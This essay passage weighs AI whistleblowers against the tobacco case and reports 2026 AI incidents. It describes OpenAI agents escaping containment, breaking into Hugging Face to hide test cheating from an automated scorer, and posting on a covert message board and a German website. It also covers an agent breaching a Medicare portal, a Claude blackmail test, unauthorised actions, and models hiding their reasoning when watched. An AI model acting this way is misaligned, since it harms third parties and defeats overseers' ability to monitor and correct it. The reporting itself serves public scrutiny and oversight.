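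There is also reason to doubt that warning about a product helps sell it. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (2026), Gioino argues that airlines found voicing fears about their own product worse than saying nothing. But Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, which Amodei has said value trust and reliability. About 300,000 businesses were using Claude when "60 Minutes" profiled the company. The critics have interests of their own. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Meta had released models that anyone could download. These motives are reasons to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

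If a warning had to show measured harm before anyone took it seriously, it could not be heeded until the harm had happened, which would be too late for the worst outcomes. Amodei's argument depends on acting early. In a 2025 dispute with Huang, he said that the ability to handle the risks was not keeping up with the technology (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 he was arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if spent on alignment, as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Newton was impatient with the letter but sympathised with people who warn about problems that have not happened yet. He pointed out that they can look foolish when the problem never arrives, even if the warning helped to prevent it.

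Wigand did not always wait for deaths either. He objected to coumarin in pipe tobacco because of a draft toxicology report. Anthropic's blackmail experiment provides roughly similar evidence. Toxicologists often give animals large doses to learn whether a substance can cause cancer, and Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude could resort to blackmail by leaving it few options. Such tests can reveal a hazard without showing how often it would hurt anyone in ordinary use.

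Safety tests of today's AI models reveal much less about the risk of extinction than about how those models behave now, because they cannot measure what a future superintelligence would do. The parallel with Wigand is therefore stronger for an employee who reports a failed safety test than for one who reports an estimated probability of extinction.

### Critics can now resign without a lawsuit

Wigand's former employer sued him, and its side hired private investigators to look into his life. Coxon's departure from Anthropic went very differently. Comparing the two cases is again an inference, but the contrast is a serious argument against treating AI researchers as Wigand's successors.

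Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He spent most of three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

His disclosure was mostly a judgement. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under but, as Stanciuc points out, did not say it was fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The closest he came to inside evidence was his remark that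 models can now detect when people are testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work. Reports of his resignation mention no leaked document, unpublished test result or concealed accident.

They also do not establish what contracts bound him, and they describe no confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement with either company. Anthropic did not need a special clause to keep the equity he gave up, because staff shares vested only after six months and he left two months before that. Kokotajlo's shares, by contrast, had already vested.

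Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment, but some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising increasingly capable AI, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction but kept building it, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they feared that less careful rivals would build it first. City AM noted that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan had recently joined more than 1,000 AI workers in calling for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI.

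These accounts mention no lawsuit or attack on Coxon's character.

Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned publicly in February 2026. Like Coxon, he spoke in general terms. According to Rogelberg, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Neither man's public warning tested the protection that Wigand lacked. Coxon voiced a fear that senior people at Anthropic were voicing too, so the company had little to gain by punishing him. Wigand contradicted his former chief executive's sworn testimony and disclosed confidential information to do it. A closer parallel would be an Anthropic employee giving a television programme a test result that the company had decided to withhold. OpenAI's disputed reason for firing its three safety researchers that autumn was that they had mishandled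 information, not that they had voiced alarming opinions. This suggests that an AI company may tolerate a gloomy forecast more readily than losing control of its information.

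## Do AI companies know more about the risks than they say?

The case against the cigarette makers was that they knew of a harm, denied it in public and acted to suppress the evidence. At Brown & Williamson, the knowledge was shown in the general counsel's 1963 memorandum on nicotine, the denial came in the chief executive's 1994 testimony to Congress and, if Wigand is right, the suppression included rewriting the Vancouver minutes. Using this pattern as a three-part test for AI companies is an inference, and the senators and auditors who examined those companies in 2026 do not frame their findings this way.

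Denial, in the tobacco sense, requires a false statement about something the company knew. An AI company can keep information from the public without making such a statement, for example by reporting an incident months late or by publishing a conclusion while withholding the evidence behind it. It may also not know how dangerous its models are, in which case it is not hiding the answer.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

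In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack software. The agents escaped the isolated systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to cheat on the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to hide the cheating from the automated scorer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

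OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own chronology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
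| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident and began repairs. Testing later resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents escaped again and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
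| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to their part in the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly took responsibility |

OpenAI admitted its role a day after discovering it, but was slower to reveal the warning signs. Some of its staff had known since May that agents were getting around their restrictions, yet OpenAI did not describe the message board in public until 5 August, at a security conference.

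The company says the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board, although on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than a decision to hide it. Wigand, by contrast, says he handed the Vancouver minutes directly to his company's president.

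But months before the attack, two employees did warn senior executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Staff had raised concerns about security practices before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

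Both reports support Saunders's testimony that OpenAI had serious security weaknesses while telling the public that it took security seriously. Of the evidence about OpenAI, this comes closest to showing that the company knew of a risk and denied it. However, the two employees were warning about poor monitoring, not about agents that had already escaped. And a promise to take security seriously is too vague to prove false, whereas the tobacco company's own papers contradicted its denials about nicotine.

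Three days after OpenAI took responsibility, one of its staff told Time anonymously that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) also points to two earlier disclosures. The day before its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI announced that it had shut down another internal model after an escape. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access and e-mailed a researcher.

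Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it. Outsiders who followed the field could learn of this expectation, but not how often smaller escapes were already happening.

### The limits on the outside audit

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and they published a 91-page report. But it asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, lists other limits:

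- The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They could not use the internal model that led the attack.
- Their remit left out the agents' earlier escape attempts and what happened after OpenAI discovered the attack.
- OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity.

METR called the access OpenAI gave it an "excellent precedent". In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it added that, other than what the report noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not censor the findings, but it does not cover the weeks METR was not asked to examine. Unlike Brown & Williamson, OpenAI invited outside scientists to read its files and publish what they found, though it chose which week they would study.

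The missing logs would be evidence of suppression if someone had deleted them to hide what the agents did. Kahn reports no evidence of that and treats the gap as an unanswered question.

Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent Altman seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark to Time and asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped and acted without authorisation. He also asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information, and when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches.

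Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had known about the posts by June and had tried to cut off access. One of Blumenthal's questions was why OpenAI had not disclosed this.

If the researchers are right about June, the website is the best evidence that OpenAI knew of something important and withheld it. OpenAI's August account mentioned "rare cases" in which agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate during training, and gave what it called a hypothetical example. The cases may have been rare as a share of a vast number of training tasks, but few readers would have guessed that they could include thousands of messages on someone else's website. The August account would then be a partial disclosure. To show denial, Blumenthal would need a statement that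 OpenAI knew to be false.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Blumenthal publicly. It did respond to Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, who made separate requests on 10 September. A spokesman said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Hawley then invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September and says Altman declined. At that hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

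Declining to testify is not suppression, and the authorities can get the facts in other ways. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Such documents could show what OpenAI's executives knew, as Brown & Williamson's documents did about its own.

OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn would count as suppression if OpenAI was punishing them for warning outsiders. Blumenthal's letter had cited a post from the X account of one of them, Tomek Korbak, about how hard OpenAI's new model was to monitor. There is no public evidence that the post was connected to his dismissal.

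### The Medicare breach and the other incidents

Australia waited much longer than Hugging Face for an explanation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). But the incident may have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

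Coker dates the breach to June, while Albanese gave the date as 18 July (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The government learned of it in September, roughly two or three months later. Albanese said it took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

This is clearly late disclosure, but how much blame OpenAI deserves depends on when it found out. The company took a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it may have discovered the Medicare breach only while searching old records, which would make the delay mostly a failure of monitoring. If it knew in the summer, it went weeks without telling the Australian government that someone had been inside the government's systems. In neither case would OpenAI have publicly denied the breach or destroyed evidence of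 it.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). These cases support the remark to Time that similar things had been happening inside the company, and they show that the public usually heard about them several months after they happened.

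OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish most of them, and a company following the tobacco pattern would have kept quiet. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, require companies to report an incident only if it poses a catastrophic risk. The threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion, the same one that limits SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Booth notes that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

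However, Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, says that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed. If he is right, OpenAI helped keep disclosure voluntary. Lobbying can leave the public knowing less, as rewriting minutes can, though the two are not the same. And because OpenAI decides what to publish, there may be more than the 19 cases.

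### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR see internal evidence that it would not show the public. METR's two reports on Anthropic in autumn 2026 are therefore unusually direct evidence of how much the company's private knowledge differed from its public statements.

In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

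Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Right to Warn signatories had claimed in 2024 that AI companies held this kind of non-public information about how well their safeguards worked. Anthropic publicly disclosed only part of what it knew, and the omission made it look better. But METR agreed with the company's main public claim, which makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of denial. Anthropic also did not suppress the evidence as a tobacco company would have, because it showed the examples to METR, which went on to publish an unflattering conclusion.

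METR published its second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and improve the safeguards. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

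That is a reasonable fear. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, releasing it could worsen the race that Anthropic warns about. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. Brown & Williamson made a similar argument when it persuaded a Kentucky court that Wigand might reveal trade secrets. But the public could have learned that nicotine was addictive without learning how to make a cigarette, while evidence that AI research is dangerous may be harder to separate from instructions for doing it.

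METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating progress. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

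The August understatement is the closest METR found to Anthropic saying the opposite of what it knew. But Anthropic had reported some acceleration, and METR did not accuse it of lying. Anthropic may have misjudged a fast-moving trend. Calling this denial would require knowing what its staff had measured before the August report came out, and most of the relevant evidence is redacted.

Anthropic also disclosed failures of its own that summer. According to Kahn, the company said that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on computer systems during several cybersecurity tests, and that the company had temporarily paused high-risk evaluations and some training. These admissions came after the Hugging Face attack had made such incidents front-page news, so they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have volunteered without that publicity.

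### Bad news that the companies publish

AI developers routinely publish system cards, which describe a model's test results and known faults, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Brown & Williamson, by contrast, kept its nicotine research from the public. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than before and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched. Blumenthal asked why the company had released it anyway. That is a fair question about OpenAI's judgement, but he could ask it only because OpenAI had published the problem.

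Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. By Wigand's account, Brown & Williamson kept coumarin in its pipe tobacco because removing it would hurt sales. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up a launch and let a named executive explain why. But senators and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI at the time, so the decision may reflect outside pressure as much as candour.

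If AI companies were hiding what their products could do, their staff should see today's AI very differently from everyone else. Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

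Employees and the public agree about what AI can do now, which is evidence against a large secret about its abilities. It is much weaker evidence about risk, because both groups could agree that AI writes good software while only employees know how often its safeguards fail. The groups differ about 2030, but those answers are forecasts, and Anthropic published the difference. Employees may expect more because they see the research up close, or because people who expect great things from AI are more likely to work there. Both groups' answers come from a survey run by a company with an interest in the subject.

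### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work with unreleased models that are generally more capable than those on sale. On 24 November Axios reported that some of them feared these systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared more about winning the AI race. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some staff wanted all training of new models to stop, while other researchers believed that people would always be able to control AI, however powerful it became.

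That many interviews make it unlikely that Axios was relying on one disgruntled employee, and they are good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies. They cannot show how many staff share the fears, because the people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. Readers also cannot tell whether a given source runs safety tests on an unreleased model or has only heard colleagues discuss it, and even a well-placed source may be wrong about how dangerous a model is. The anonymous remark to Time was easier to check than fears about what an unreleased model might do, because it was about past incidents, some of which OpenAI later published.

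A source may ask for anonymity because a confidentiality agreement covers the subject, or simply to avoid a quarrel at work, so anonymity alone does not show that the companies are silencing people. Some AI researchers criticise their employers under their own names and have considerable freedom to discuss their work, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

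One of the sources' main worries was that models can mislead the people testing them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote under his own name in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are consistent with this concern. If Selsam is right, a company could publish all its test results and the public could still underestimate the risks, because the company would be underestimating them too.
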